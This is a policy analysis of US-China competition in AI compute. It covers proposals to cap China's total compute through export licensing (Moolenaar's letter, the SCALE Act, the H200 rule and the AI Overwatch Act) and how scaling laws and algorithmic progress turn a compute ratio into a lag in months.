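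Electricity is China's clearest advantage. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, while the United States has added roughly 200. Jason Hsu argues in *Trump's H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race* that power supply, data centers and the speed of deployment now matter more than denying China individual chips. Feith, his colleague at the Hudson Institute, disagrees. He thinks talent, capital, energy and data will all affect the competition, but that compute is likely to be decisive.

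Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the most developed argument that using AI matters more than inventing it. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) describes his view that Washington is preparing for a sprint to AGI when the real contest is a "diffusion marathon", in which each country spreads AI through its economy over decades. Ding compares AI to electricity. In a South China Morning Post interview that Climateer Investing's *China vs. USA* (2026) reposted, he says the Soviet Union was a leading innovator in electricity, but by 1970 the United States had spread it most widely. Even there, productivity rose only four decades after the first electric dynamo, because the gains depended on further inventions such as steam turbines. Ding would therefore judge a country by how well it spreads new technology to small businesses in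 places like Iowa or Qinghai, more than by its best laboratories.

Graylin applies similar reasoning to the present. He puts the US lead in frontier models at two to three months in spring 2026, down from 12 to 14 months, even though Washington was tightening controls as it shrank. If Chinese models are nearly as good and cost about a tenth as much, the advantage goes to whoever uses models best. A lead of a few months is worth little to users who are much further behind the frontier than that. For example, US planners reportedly used a 20-month-old Claude model for operations against Iran, because certifying a newer one for secret work can take more than a year.

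Many American analysts accept some version of this. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races with China, including one to bring AI into national security agencies and another to bring it into the economy. A July 2025 CNAS commentary argues that the country with the most advanced models will not necessarily gain the largest economic and military advantages.

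Even if Ding is right, total compute matters, because every use of AI needs inference compute and a country that spreads AI through its whole economy needs a lot of it. Corvino likewise says that totals matter most for diffusion. Ding's argument is therefore a better reason to ignore the size of the largest cluster than to ignore the national total. Graylin's partial answer is that small Chinese models can run on laptops and phones, so not all of this use needs AI chips in data centers.

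Compute is also hard to separate from talent and algorithms. Patel told Huang that China's many excellent researchers worried him more, because compute makes them productive. Chinese developers themselves complain of the shortage. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories have 10 to 100 times as much compute and called this the most significant Chinese disadvantage, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

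Wang used to think China was better placed in the long run because it had almost every advantage except compute, but he has changed his mind. In November 2026 he wrote in Freedom Frequency that the compute gap was still widening, with the United States at roughly seven times China's capacity. He expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones.

Much of this disagreement is about how fast AI will advance and spread. If AI spreads over decades, as electricity did, a compute lead in 2027 may matter little by 2050, and Chan's warning that controls may speed up Chinese chipmaking becomes more important. If AI systems soon take over most AI research, as Anthropic expects, China's strengths in talent and algorithms could count for less.

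### How the positions compare

The table sorts the main positions by whether total compute matters more than chip quality and whether Washington can cap China's total.

| Who | Does the total matter more than chip quality? | Can Washington cap it? |
|---|---|---|
| Moolenaar, in 2025 | Yes | Yes, at 10% of the US total |
| McGuire, Institute for Progress, Anthropic | Yes | Yes, and it should keep the total as low as possible |
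| Phillips-Robins and Tan | Yes | Yes, at about an eighth or a ninth of the US total |
| Corvino | Not for building the best models | Would control the best chips instead |
| Harithas | Concentration matters more until one model needs millions of chips | Controls can raise the cost of competing, but China can hide its chips |
| Huang | Largely, up to a threshold | No |
| Chan | Efficiency, adoption and robotics matter as well | Controls slow China for now but may speed up its chipmaking |
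| Ding | Use across the economy matters more than either | His argument does not depend on it |
| Graylin | Use across the economy matters more than either | No, and trying speeds up Chinese chipmaking |
| Wang | Compute is China's main constraint | Controls are working so far |

Some of these differences are about values or about how soon AI will transform the economy. Others are disagreements of fact, which evidence can at least narrow:

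- **What a compute lead buys.** Patel thinks any extra compute improves a country's AI, while Huang thinks China already has enough to build dangerous models. Chan thinks better algorithms make up for part of the shortage.
- **Whether weak chips add up.** Huang says that China can simply connect more of them. Corvino says that the links between chips make this fail for the largest training runs.
- **Whether China will concentrate its chips.** Harithas expects the state to gather them for at least one laboratory, and Corvino thinks competition between companies makes that difficult.
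- **How much compute China has.** Wang's ratio of seven to one and Huang's of 100 to one can't both be right, and smuggled and hidden chips make any count uncertain.
- **How fast Chinese chipmaking will grow.** Huang thinks that Huawei can already fill the gap Nvidia leaves. McGuire expects Huawei's output to fall from 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even on generous assumptions. They also disagree about whether American sales would slow Huawei down.
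- **Whether the US lead has shrunk.** Graylin put it at two to three months in the spring of 2026, and Wang put it at six to nine months in November.

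## How a cap on total compute would work

In his August 2025 letter for the House Select Committee on the CCP, Moolenaar asked BIS to allow a sale of AI chips to China only if it meets two conditions. The chip may be only slightly better than the best chip China makes in quantity, and the sale must leave China's total compute at no more than 10% of the US total. An order for a million slow chips could meet the first condition but still push China's total over the limit.

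### The August 2025 proposal

BIS would first identify the best AI chip that China produces at a "commercially relevant scale". In August 2025 that was Huawei's Ascend 910C. Prototypes would not count, so a Chinese company could not raise the limit by building a few very fast chips. BIS would then measure the chip in four ways that its export rules already use: total processing performance (TPP), performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. American companies could sell chips to China that are marginally better than the Chinese chip on those measures.

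BIS needs to measure chips in several ways because any limit on processing speed alone would allow chips like the H20, which has fast memory. The H200 would probably fail a test that used several measures, because its lead over the 910C in both processing speed and memory bandwidth seems more than marginal.

Moolenaar calls this limit a rolling technical threshold because it rises as China's best chip improves. US officials have tended to tie the limit to American chips instead. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended sales of the H20 by calling it Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip, and Phillips-Robins and Tan, writing in AI Frontiers, cite reports that the administration plans to sell chips about 18 months behind the state of the art. That approach gives China better chips as Nvidia improves, even if Huawei doesn't.

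Once a year, US intelligence agencies would then assess, with medium or high confidence, how good China's chips are and how many it can make. BIS would use the result to set the threshold and estimate China's total compute. Phillips-Robins and Tan doubt that intelligence agencies are suited to this kind of commercial work, and would have the government use industry sources as well. Any estimate of the total has to account for how many chips China already has, how many its factories can make, how many it imports and smuggles, and how long each kind lasts.

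The last step is to apply the ceiling to license applications. Moolenaar defines China's total as the chips it makes plus the chips sold into China. For each application, BIS would calculate how much the order would add to that total and could refuse the license if China would end up above 10% of the US total.

Moolenaar's letter doesn't specify whether the sum covers one year or every chip in service. He writes that US companies were deploying around 14 million AI chips in 2025, while Huawei could make at most 200,000. If the cap applied to one year and BIS counted chips, China's limit would have been 1.4 million, and it could have bought 1.2 million on top of Huawei's 200,000. That would have covered nearly all of the 1.3 million H20s that three Chinese firms had on order. However, the 14 million is also close to what CSIS projected for the entire US stock at the end of 2025, so it may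 not be a yearly figure. A cap on the stock fits Moolenaar's purpose better, because he wants to limit the compute that a nation "possesses".

### Smuggled and rented chips

The letter does not mention smuggled chips. An intelligence estimate could include them, since they are physically in China. But if BIS calculated the total from Chinese production and its own license records, it would miss smuggled chips, and each one would add to China's compute without counting toward the cap.

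Moolenaar would regulate rented chips separately, allowing Chinese customers to rent only chips that meet the same technical threshold as chips for sale. Cloud providers would check who their customers are, log each job, and turn away military users and anyone in China trying to train a frontier model. He thinks this would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and let providers monitor what they do. But he does not count rented chips toward the 10%, so if BIS refused a Chinese company's order, the company could rent similar chips in Malaysia without raising China's official total.

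The effect of a cap depends heavily on whether it counts the compute Chinese companies use abroad. US cloud companies own about 16 million H100-equivalents, so a 10% ceiling would be about 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's central estimate is that about 1.8 million are inside China, or 11% of the US total. Adding the roughly 1 million that Chinese companies use abroad brings China's total to 2.8 million, or about 18%. Before sales could resume, the US stock would have to grow by an eighth if the cap counted only compute inside China, or by three-quarters if it also counted compute used abroad.

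### The rule as a formula

A ceiling on China's stock comes down to one line of arithmetic:

*Permitted sales = (ceiling share × US stock) − China's working stock − China's expected output*

All quantities have to be in the same unit, such as H100-equivalents. BIS subtracts from the cap the chips that China's own factories are expected to make during the license period, because China will have those chips whatever BIS decides. If the result is negative, BIS approves no licenses.

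Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 14, roughly Wang's seven-to-one ratio. A ceiling of 10 percent of the US stock is 10 units, so China is already 4 over, and sales stop until the US stock reaches 140. If, for illustration, the US stock triples every year, that takes about four months (3^0.31 ≈ 1.4, and 0.31 years is 3.7 months).

The four-month wait assumes that China adds no compute in the meantime. If its factories make 7 units a year, the wait is about six months. The wait is also about six months if China adds nothing and the US stock only doubles each year. If BIS updates its figures only once a year, sales could stay blocked until the next assessment, long after China has dropped below the ceiling.

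The table continues the example for two years. It assumes that Chinese factories make 7 units in the first year and 14 in the second, that no chips wear out, and that at the end of each year China buys everything the rule allows.

| | US stock | 10% ceiling | China's stock before purchases | Permitted sales | Absolute gap after sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 10 | 14 | 0 | 86 |
| End of year 1 | 300 | 30 | 21 | 9 | 270 |
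| End of year 2 | 900 | 90 | 44 | 46 | 810 |

The US has ten times as much compute as China at the end of both years, while the absolute gap triples from 270 to 810. These figures don't measure the capability of each country's AI. China's allowance grows fivefold, from 9 to 46, and in the second year it can buy more than three times as much compute as it makes. So a 10% cap is fairly generous when the US stock is growing quickly.

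The cap becomes strict when US growth slows. Suppose that in the third year the US stock grows by only 20%, to 1,080, while Chinese output doubles again to 28. The ceiling is now 108, but China's own production brings its stock to 118 even if it buys no American chips that year. BIS would have to stop all sales, and China would still exceed the ceiling. Because the cap works only through licenses, it cannot hold China to 10% once Chinese production alone can push its stock past the ceiling.

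BIS would also have to choose the date of the US figure. In the first year of the example, the ceiling is 10 if BIS uses the stock in January and 30 if it uses a forecast for December. The January figure would block all sales that year, while the December figure would allow some. But if American companies built fewer data centers than forecast, China would end up with more than its share.

### When the estimate is wrong

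At the end of the first year in the table, officials believe that China has 21 units and permit sales of 9. If they have missed 6 units that Chinese companies smuggled in or hid, China really has 27, and they should have permitted only 3. China then ends the year with 36 units, or 12% of the US total.

If officials find the missing 6 units a year later, the formula partly corrects the mistake, because BIS then subtracts China's true stock and permits sales of 40 instead of 46. China has still had 6 extra units for a year. The correction also depends on fast US growth. If the US stock had grown by only 50 percent in the second year, to 450, the ceiling would be 45 and China would already have 50. BIS could refuse every new license but could not take back chips it had already approved. China would stay over the ceiling until some of its chips wore out or the US stock grew enough. Phillips-Robins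 and Tan raise the same concern about yearly estimates.

Missing some chips every year is worse than missing them once. If officials overlook 6 new units annually and each chip lasts four years, their count is 24 units too low by the end of the fourth year. The error then stays at that level, because the oldest hidden chips fail as new ones arrive.

Errors of this kind are likely. Phillips-Robins and Tan note that the Commerce Department expected Huawei to make 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the number at about 800,000, which McGuire considered double the highest public estimate. The difference of 600,000 chips equals about 200,000 H100-equivalents if they are all 910Bs and 460,000 if they are all 910Cs. The gap between these estimates of one company's output in one year is therefore between 13% and 29% of a 1.6 million H100-equivalent ceiling on China's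 total.

Officials can also overestimate China's stock. They would then block sales that the ceiling allows, and American companies would lose a year of orders. BIS could permit more the next year, but by then some customers might have moved to Huawei. Phillips-Robins and Tan think the government has to decide which mistake it would rather make. If it worries more about underestimating China's stock, it should aim for a stricter ratio than it needs, such as 12 to 1 to be reasonably sure of 10 to 1. If it worries more about lost business, it should lean toward allowing sales.

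### Limits in earlier and current rules

The United States has twice written limits on the quantity of chips into its rules. The first was the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. Close allies could buy as many chips as they liked, while China remained under a presumption of denial. Most other countries each received an allocation of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

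These allocations were fixed amounts, so they would not have grown with the US stock as a 10% share would. Chips a country already had did not count against them, and neither did small orders of up to about 1,700 H100s. Since China had no allocation, the allocations could affect its total only by making it harder for China to obtain chips through other countries.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced the framework, and its November rule on rented chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), formally rescinded it. So there is no track record showing how well BIS can run a system of national allocations.

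The second limit, in the January 2026 rule on the H200, is in force. The rule covers chips that were already on sale in the United States and have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These include the H200, AMD's MI325X and slower chips, but not Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Before BIS will consider an application case by case, the seller must show that exports of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of shipments to customers in the United States. Exports and shipments are both measured in TPP, and US shipments are counted from the product's launch to the date of the application.

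This limit is much easier to apply than a 10% cap. The seller supplies the shipment figures, which BIS can check against company records, and nobody has to estimate how many chips are in China.

But the rule limits only sales. It doesn't count the chips China already has, the ones it makes, or the ones its companies smuggle or rent. Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 10. If American customers buy 20 units of an approved chip and Chinese customers buy 10, the purchases comply with the rule, but the ratio falls from 10:1 to 6:1. If both sides keep buying on those terms, the ratio moves toward 2:1, and Chinese production lowers it further. In practice the fall would be slower, because American companies also buy Blackwell chips that China cannot buy. Phillips-Robins and Tan expect the gap to narrow further if the government later applies the same 50% limit to more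 powerful chips.

BIS explained the conditions partly as a way to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed" those of the United States. China could have 90% as much compute as the United States and still meet that standard, so BIS was not aiming for anything like a ten-to-one US lead.

The rule also contains no total, so analysts have to estimate it. CNAS put it at about 900,000 H200-equivalents, while Phillips-Robins and Tan wrote in April 2026 that the rule could allow as many as 2 million H200s. Since the limit is half of US shipments, the lower figure implies that American customers had received about 1.8 million and the higher one about 4 million. Nvidia does not publish US shipments by model, so outsiders have to guess. Estimates also depend on which products are included, because each has its own limit, and on the date, because each limit rises as Americans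 buy more of the product. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by April. The rule would block more than half of those orders if the lower estimate is right, but very few if the higher one is.

An H200 has the same processing speed as an H100, so each counts as one H100-equivalent. Sales of 0.9 to 2 million H200s would therefore increase China's compute by 32% to 71% from ChinaTalk's central estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A 10% cap using the same estimate would permit no sales.

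### The SCALE Act

In April 2026, Moolenaar put his proposal into a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act. The bill sets numbers that his letter left vague. An exported chip could have at most 110% of the performance of the best chip that China or another adversary makes in quantity. To count as made in quantity, a chip would have to meet at least 25% of the adversaries' yearly demand for AI hardware.

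Corvino prefers this bill to the 10% cap, but the bill contains a tighter cap of its own. Commerce would review a license under a presumption of denial if the sale would take adversaries' AI hardware above 5% of the US total. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026) describes this as a safeguard against adversaries closing the gap. A presumption of denial is a little weaker than the flat "policy of denial" for chips above the 110% limit, because officials can still make exceptions.

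The 5% limit would be hard to meet because of what it counts. The numerator includes all chips installed in China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, even smuggled ones, plus chips elsewhere that companies from those countries can rent or otherwise use remotely. The denominator includes only hardware that is physically in the United States and intended for use there, which leaves out American companies' data centers abroad. Phillips-Robins and Tan's range of 9:1 to 12:1 for the US lead puts China alone at 8% to 11% of the US total in April 2026. On those figures, the presumption of denial would apply from the first day. Even if China's stock didn't grow, the US stock would have to grow by a factor of 1.7 to 2.2 before the presumption lifted.

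The bill's wording could make the count much larger. The House text includes any hardware "accessible to" a Chinese company. If a Chinese company may legally rent from a large American cloud provider, it is unclear whether the count would include only the chips it rents or every chip it could rent. If it included every chip, adversaries would be far above 5% for as long as the provider was allowed to serve them. The bill also appears to require a separate share for each measure of performance, including processing and memory. China has many H20s, so its share of memory bandwidth is probably larger than its share of processing speed. Sales would face a presumption of denial as soon as either share passed 5%.

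The performance limit also requires officials to estimate quantities, which weakens Corvino's argument that it is easier to check than a cap. To decide whether a Chinese chip meets 25% of demand, they have to estimate how many of that model China makes and how many AI chips Chinese companies want. Commerce must refuse all sales if no single model qualifies, which could easily happen because Chinese demand exceeds supply and Huawei divides its production among several models.

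The bill keeps the January rule's 50% limit on each product, so a sale would have to satisfy three separate limits. The bill's aims also conflict. It seeks to slow China's chip industry by "crowding out" Chinese chips in their home market with American hardware, but that would take very large sales, which the 5% ceiling would prevent.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

The SCALE Act was still in committee in August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 8306 (119th) Bill Overview*. In FDD Action's *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026), a June letter, more than 20 analysts and advocates, including McGuire and Feith, asked congressional leaders to add five measures to the annual defense bill, but the SCALE Act was not among them.

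Other export controls have made more progress in Congress. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on December 9 that the House's final version of the defense bill included three of them and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. The Chip Security Act is about tracking where chips end up, and the Match Act about getting allies to align their controls on chipmaking equipment. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months.

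The AI Overwatch Act comes closest to a cap on total compute. The June version, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would require Commerce to certify to Congress that the sale of a weaker chip would not harm the US lead in "total nationally-installed processing power". Commerce would have to do this at least 30 days before approving the license. The bill sets no numerical threshold for harm, so officials would have to judge how much change is too much. Because it refers to chips installed in each country, it would not cover those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

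The June text also bans sales of most data center chips first marketed after January 1, 2026, if their TPP is 4,800 or more, which is under a third of an H100's. American companies could then sell China only older models, and the 50% allowance would matter less each year as Americans stopped buying those models.

The Senate version may be less strict about total compute. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, published by Senator Jim Banks' office in July 2026, describes conditions on US supply, end users and remote access, but none on national totals. Banks presents the act as writing the January rule's controls into law. If Congress adopts the June certification, Commerce will have to consider China's total before each sale, but it will still have no ceiling at which it must refuse a sale.

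### Choosing the ratio

The limits differ in size and in what they cover.

| Limit | How much | What counts toward it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Framework, January 2025 | 790 million TPP for each of most countries, none for China | Licensed exports through 2027, except small orders | Rescinded |
| Moolenaar's letter, August 2025 | 10% of US compute | Chinese production and chips sold to China | Proposal |
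| H200 rule, January 2026 | 50% of US shipments of the same product | Exports of that product to China and Macau | In force |
| Phillips-Robins and Tan, April 2026 | 11% to 12.5% of US compute | China's stock of chips | Proposal |
| SCALE Act, April 2026 | 5% of US compute | Chips in adversary countries and chips their companies can use remotely | In committee in August |

Moolenaar did not explain why China's share should be 10%, or why he halved the figure eight months later. The change may be partly because the bill counts more chips, but counting more chips makes the lower figure even stricter. He also endorsed Lutnick's goal of keeping more than half of the world's AI compute in the United States, which the United States could meet with 51% while China had the other 49%.

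Phillips-Robins and Tan set their proposed cap a little below the current ratio, as a compromise between exports and security. Because the cap is based on the current ratio, it would presumably have been different if they had written a year earlier or later.

A cap is harder to apply the closer it is to the actual ratio of US to Chinese compute. Wang, Parrack, and Phillips-Robins and Tan give estimates of that ratio from 7 to 1 to 12 to 1, and a 10% ceiling falls in the middle of that range. BIS would have to refuse every sale if it used Wang's figure, but could approve some at 12 to 1. Nvidia's sales for the year would then depend on which estimate BIS believed, and both Nvidia and its critics would have good reason to dispute it. A 5% ceiling would avoid most of that argument because all of these estimates put China above it. But it would also end nearly all sales, so anyone proposing it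 has to show that the extra lead is worth more than the lost exports.

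## How much capability a compute lead buys

Lowering the ceiling on China's compute from 10% to 5% of the US total would double the US lead in compute, but would not make American AI twice as good. Models improve slowly as compute grows, and better algorithms let a rival reach the same level with fewer chips. Researchers have measured both effects, mostly on small models, and their results can be used to roughly convert a compute ratio into a lead in months.

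### What ten times more compute does to a model's error

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, usually a word or part of a word. Researchers score the predictions by their loss, a measure of error that is high when the model gave a low probability to the piece that actually came next. Loss falls in a regular way as developers put more compute into training, and a scaling law is the formula for that fall:

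*Loss = E + A ÷ C^α*

C is the training compute in FLOP. E is the error that no amount of compute can remove, because nobody can predict exactly which word a writer will use next. Researchers find A and the exponent α by training models of several sizes and fitting a curve to the results. A larger α means the error falls faster as compute grows.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put the irreducible loss E at 1.9 and the compute exponent α at 0.093 for a modern design. If a model has a loss of 2.9, more compute can remove at most 1.0 of it. Ten times as much compute multiplies that removable loss by 10^−0.093, or 0.81, which lowers the total loss to 2.71. This reduces the model's uncertainty about the next word from roughly a choice among 18 equally likely words to a choice among 15. Halving the removable loss would take about 1,700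 times as much compute.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws for language models and advised developers to spend extra compute mostly on larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later researchers traced Kaplan's mistake partly to the small size of the test models. Hoffmann's exponent for how removable error falls with compute was 0.154, measured on different text. With that value, ten times more compute removes 30% of the removable error instead of 19%, and halving the removable error takes about 90 times more compute.

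These steps look small, but developers have taken many of them. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. At an exponent of 0.093, that growth alone would cut the removable error by 58%. Loss is also an imperfect guide to usefulness, because a model with slightly lower loss may do tasks that earlier models could not do at all, and the formula doesn't show which ones.

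### Why better algorithms may favor the side with more compute

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new method reaches last year's level with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats such a gain as equivalent to owning more chips.

Estimates of the yearly gain from algorithmic progress vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) puts it at about threefold, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) at about sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The estimates differ partly because companies often don't disclose how much compute they used.

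Most of these estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by replacing newer components of a small modern model with older ones and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Together, the replacements increased the compute needed by less than tenfold. Improvements that other researchers had measured accounted for another factor of less than ten. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, so most of it remained unexplained.

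Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers, the design behind current language models, with LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extending the curves to 2023 training budgets increases the difference to a factor of 352. In the formula, the transformer has a larger α, so its advantage grows as compute increases.

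Hoffmann's advice on dividing compute also saves more in larger runs, reaching about 3.7-fold by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain, or 2.1-fold a year, that Gundlach and colleagues could account for. A developer limited to tiny runs of 10^16 FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold from better algorithms, less than the 32-fold gain from a decade of hardware improvement.

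This is good evidence about small models but much weaker evidence about frontier ones. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the conclusions extend the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues had judged from published models that new algorithms have a negligible effect on the exponent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had too little data to test this. Unlike a survey of published models, an experiment can vary the algorithm alone, so the experimental result deserves more weight until someone repeats it at a larger scale.

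If it holds at the frontier, a country with less compute also gets less out of every algorithm it reads about. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version:

*Capability = T × (the smaller of Q and T)*

T is training compute and Q is the quality of the available algorithms. Suppose Q is 50 for everyone, while T is 100 for the United States and 10 for China. American capability is 100 × 50, or 5,000. Chinese capability is 10 × 10, or 100, because China has only enough compute to use algorithms up to a quality of 10. The tenfold lead in compute produces a fiftyfold lead in capability, and better algorithms would not help China until it had more chips.

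The same paper offers another interpretation of Gundlach's result. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they kept getting more compute to try them on. A country short of chips would have reason to look for methods that work well at small scale, and might find them.

It might also gain more from better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on each combination of public methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better text cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for better methods. Filtering text depends more on skill than on large clusters. However, Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from almost any text. They also think newer methods helped mainly by making very large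 training runs possible without breakdowns, a benefit their small runs could not measure.

All of this work concerns pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. Patel and Han note that many of the gains of the last two years came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. There is much less public data on how much additional compute improves the results of that stage.

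### How much compute it takes to invent an algorithm

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tested part of Anthropic's argument that a shortage of chips slows the search for efficient methods. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and used the original paper for each to estimate how many operations its experiments took and how fast the hardware was.

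About half of the innovations would still have been possible under a limit of eight H100s, and about half under a limit on total operations equal to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and could be checked without training a whole model. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

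The compute needed to develop innovations is rising from a low base. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. China already has the equivalent of millions, so no cap under discussion would bring its total close to 1,000.

Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out the failures and much of the later testing at full scale. Llama and DeepSeek are also open models, and the leading American laboratories may rely on secret methods that need more compute. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would probably run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner.

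The transformer shows how Barnett's findings fit with Gundlach's. Its inventors used eight chips that together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. But its advantage over the older design was modest in small runs and became enormous only in large ones. A laboratory with few chips can invent such a method or read about it, but may not be able to tell that it is the important one. Alex Paino, an OpenAI researcher cited by Epoch AI, says that many changes look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Barnett also weights every innovation equally, although Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the progress to two. A cap on China's total compute is therefore unlikely to stop Chinese researchers from having ideas, but it could limit how many they can test in large runs.

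### Turning a compute ratio into a lag

If the United States has ten times as much compute as China, China has today what the United States had at some point in the past. How long ago that was depends on how fast US compute has been growing. Compute that grows by a factor *g* each year grows by *g^t* in *t* years, so the lag is the *t* at which *g^t* equals the ratio:

*Lag in years = log(ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth)*

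If the ratio is 10 and compute triples every year, the lag is about 2.1 years. If hardware and algorithms together give twelvefold growth a year, the lag is about 11 months.

The two answers differ because they rest on different assumptions about how soon China gets new algorithms. The shorter lag follows if both countries get every new algorithm on the same day, so that China can reach an earlier American level of capability with less compute than the Americans needed. The longer lag follows if China's algorithms are as far behind as its chips, in which case better algorithms don't help it catch up. The real lag is probably in between. Published research and distillation shorten it, while secrecy at American laboratories lengthens it.

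Current growth rates differ from these round numbers. Epoch AI and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* both estimate that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year. The world's total stock of AI compute grows more slowly and roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A reasonable middle estimate for algorithmic progress is sixfold a year, which makes the combined growth from training compute and algorithms thirtyfold. The lags below are in months.

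| US compute divided by China's | Compute grows 3× a year | Compute grows 5× a year | Compute 5×, algorithms 6× and shared at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| 10 | 25 | 17 | 8 |
| 20 | 33 | 22 | 11 |

The last column is sensitive to the estimate of how fast algorithms improve. Epoch AI's range runs from twofold to fiftyfold a year. At a compute ratio of 10, the lag is 12 months at the low end of that range and 5 months at the high end.

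Each doubling of the ratio of US to Chinese compute adds the same number of months to China's lag. Going from 10 to 20, the difference between Moolenaar's first ceiling and the SCALE Act's, adds 2.5 to 7.5 months. Going from 20 to 40 would add the same again but would mean halving China's total a second time. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calculates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That ratio of about 7 corresponds to a lag of 7 to 22 months.

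If the ratio of US to Chinese training compute stays fixed, China's lag in months is constant while growth is steady and lengthens only if growth slows. If both countries' compute grows fivefold a year, with the US total going from 100 to 500 to 2,500 and China's from 10 to 50 to 250, China is always 17 months behind on hardware alone. If growth then drops to 2.5-fold a year, the current rate for newly sold chips, when the totals are 100 and 10, a year later the United States has 250 and China has 25, a level the United States passed 22 months earlier. The lag keeps lengthening until it settles at 30 months, about two and a half years after the slowdown. The longer lag doesn't put American models further ahead in capability, because the ratio is still ten and each month brings less progress.

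Growth in training compute may well slow before 2030. Developers have been using more chips and also training for longer, with the length of runs growing about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027, because runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile. Training compute would then grow about 3.6-fold a year, and a tenfold lead would equal 22 months of growth.

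Money is a larger constraint. Training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar rises only about 50% a year. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that together they had 15 to 20% at the end of 2025. If they kept quadrupling their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production. To keep up fourfold growth, the industry would then have to more than double its spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

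The formula treats the two countries as moving separately along the same curve, but a follower can learn from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this learning. In its model, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, so a tenfold lead makes research about 3.2 times as fast. The follower starts six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's knowledge. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy and needs 12 months to close the gap. With as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months.

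Gan chose these inputs as illustrations, not measurements, but the model shows why compute could matter more to Amodei's plan than the present lag suggests. Chinese laboratories can follow closely by copying while American ones keep advancing. If the American laboratories pause to work on safety, the Chinese ones have to do more of the research themselves, which takes chips.

### One training run, one laboratory and one country

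The formula works for any compute ratio, but the ratio between the two countries' total compute can be very different from the ratio between their best laboratories or their largest training runs.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google DeepMind used about 1.58 million and Anthropic about 1.19 million. ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China at about the same time was 2.8 million. If the Chinese government could have given all those chips to one laboratory, that laboratory would have had 60% more processing speed than OpenAI.

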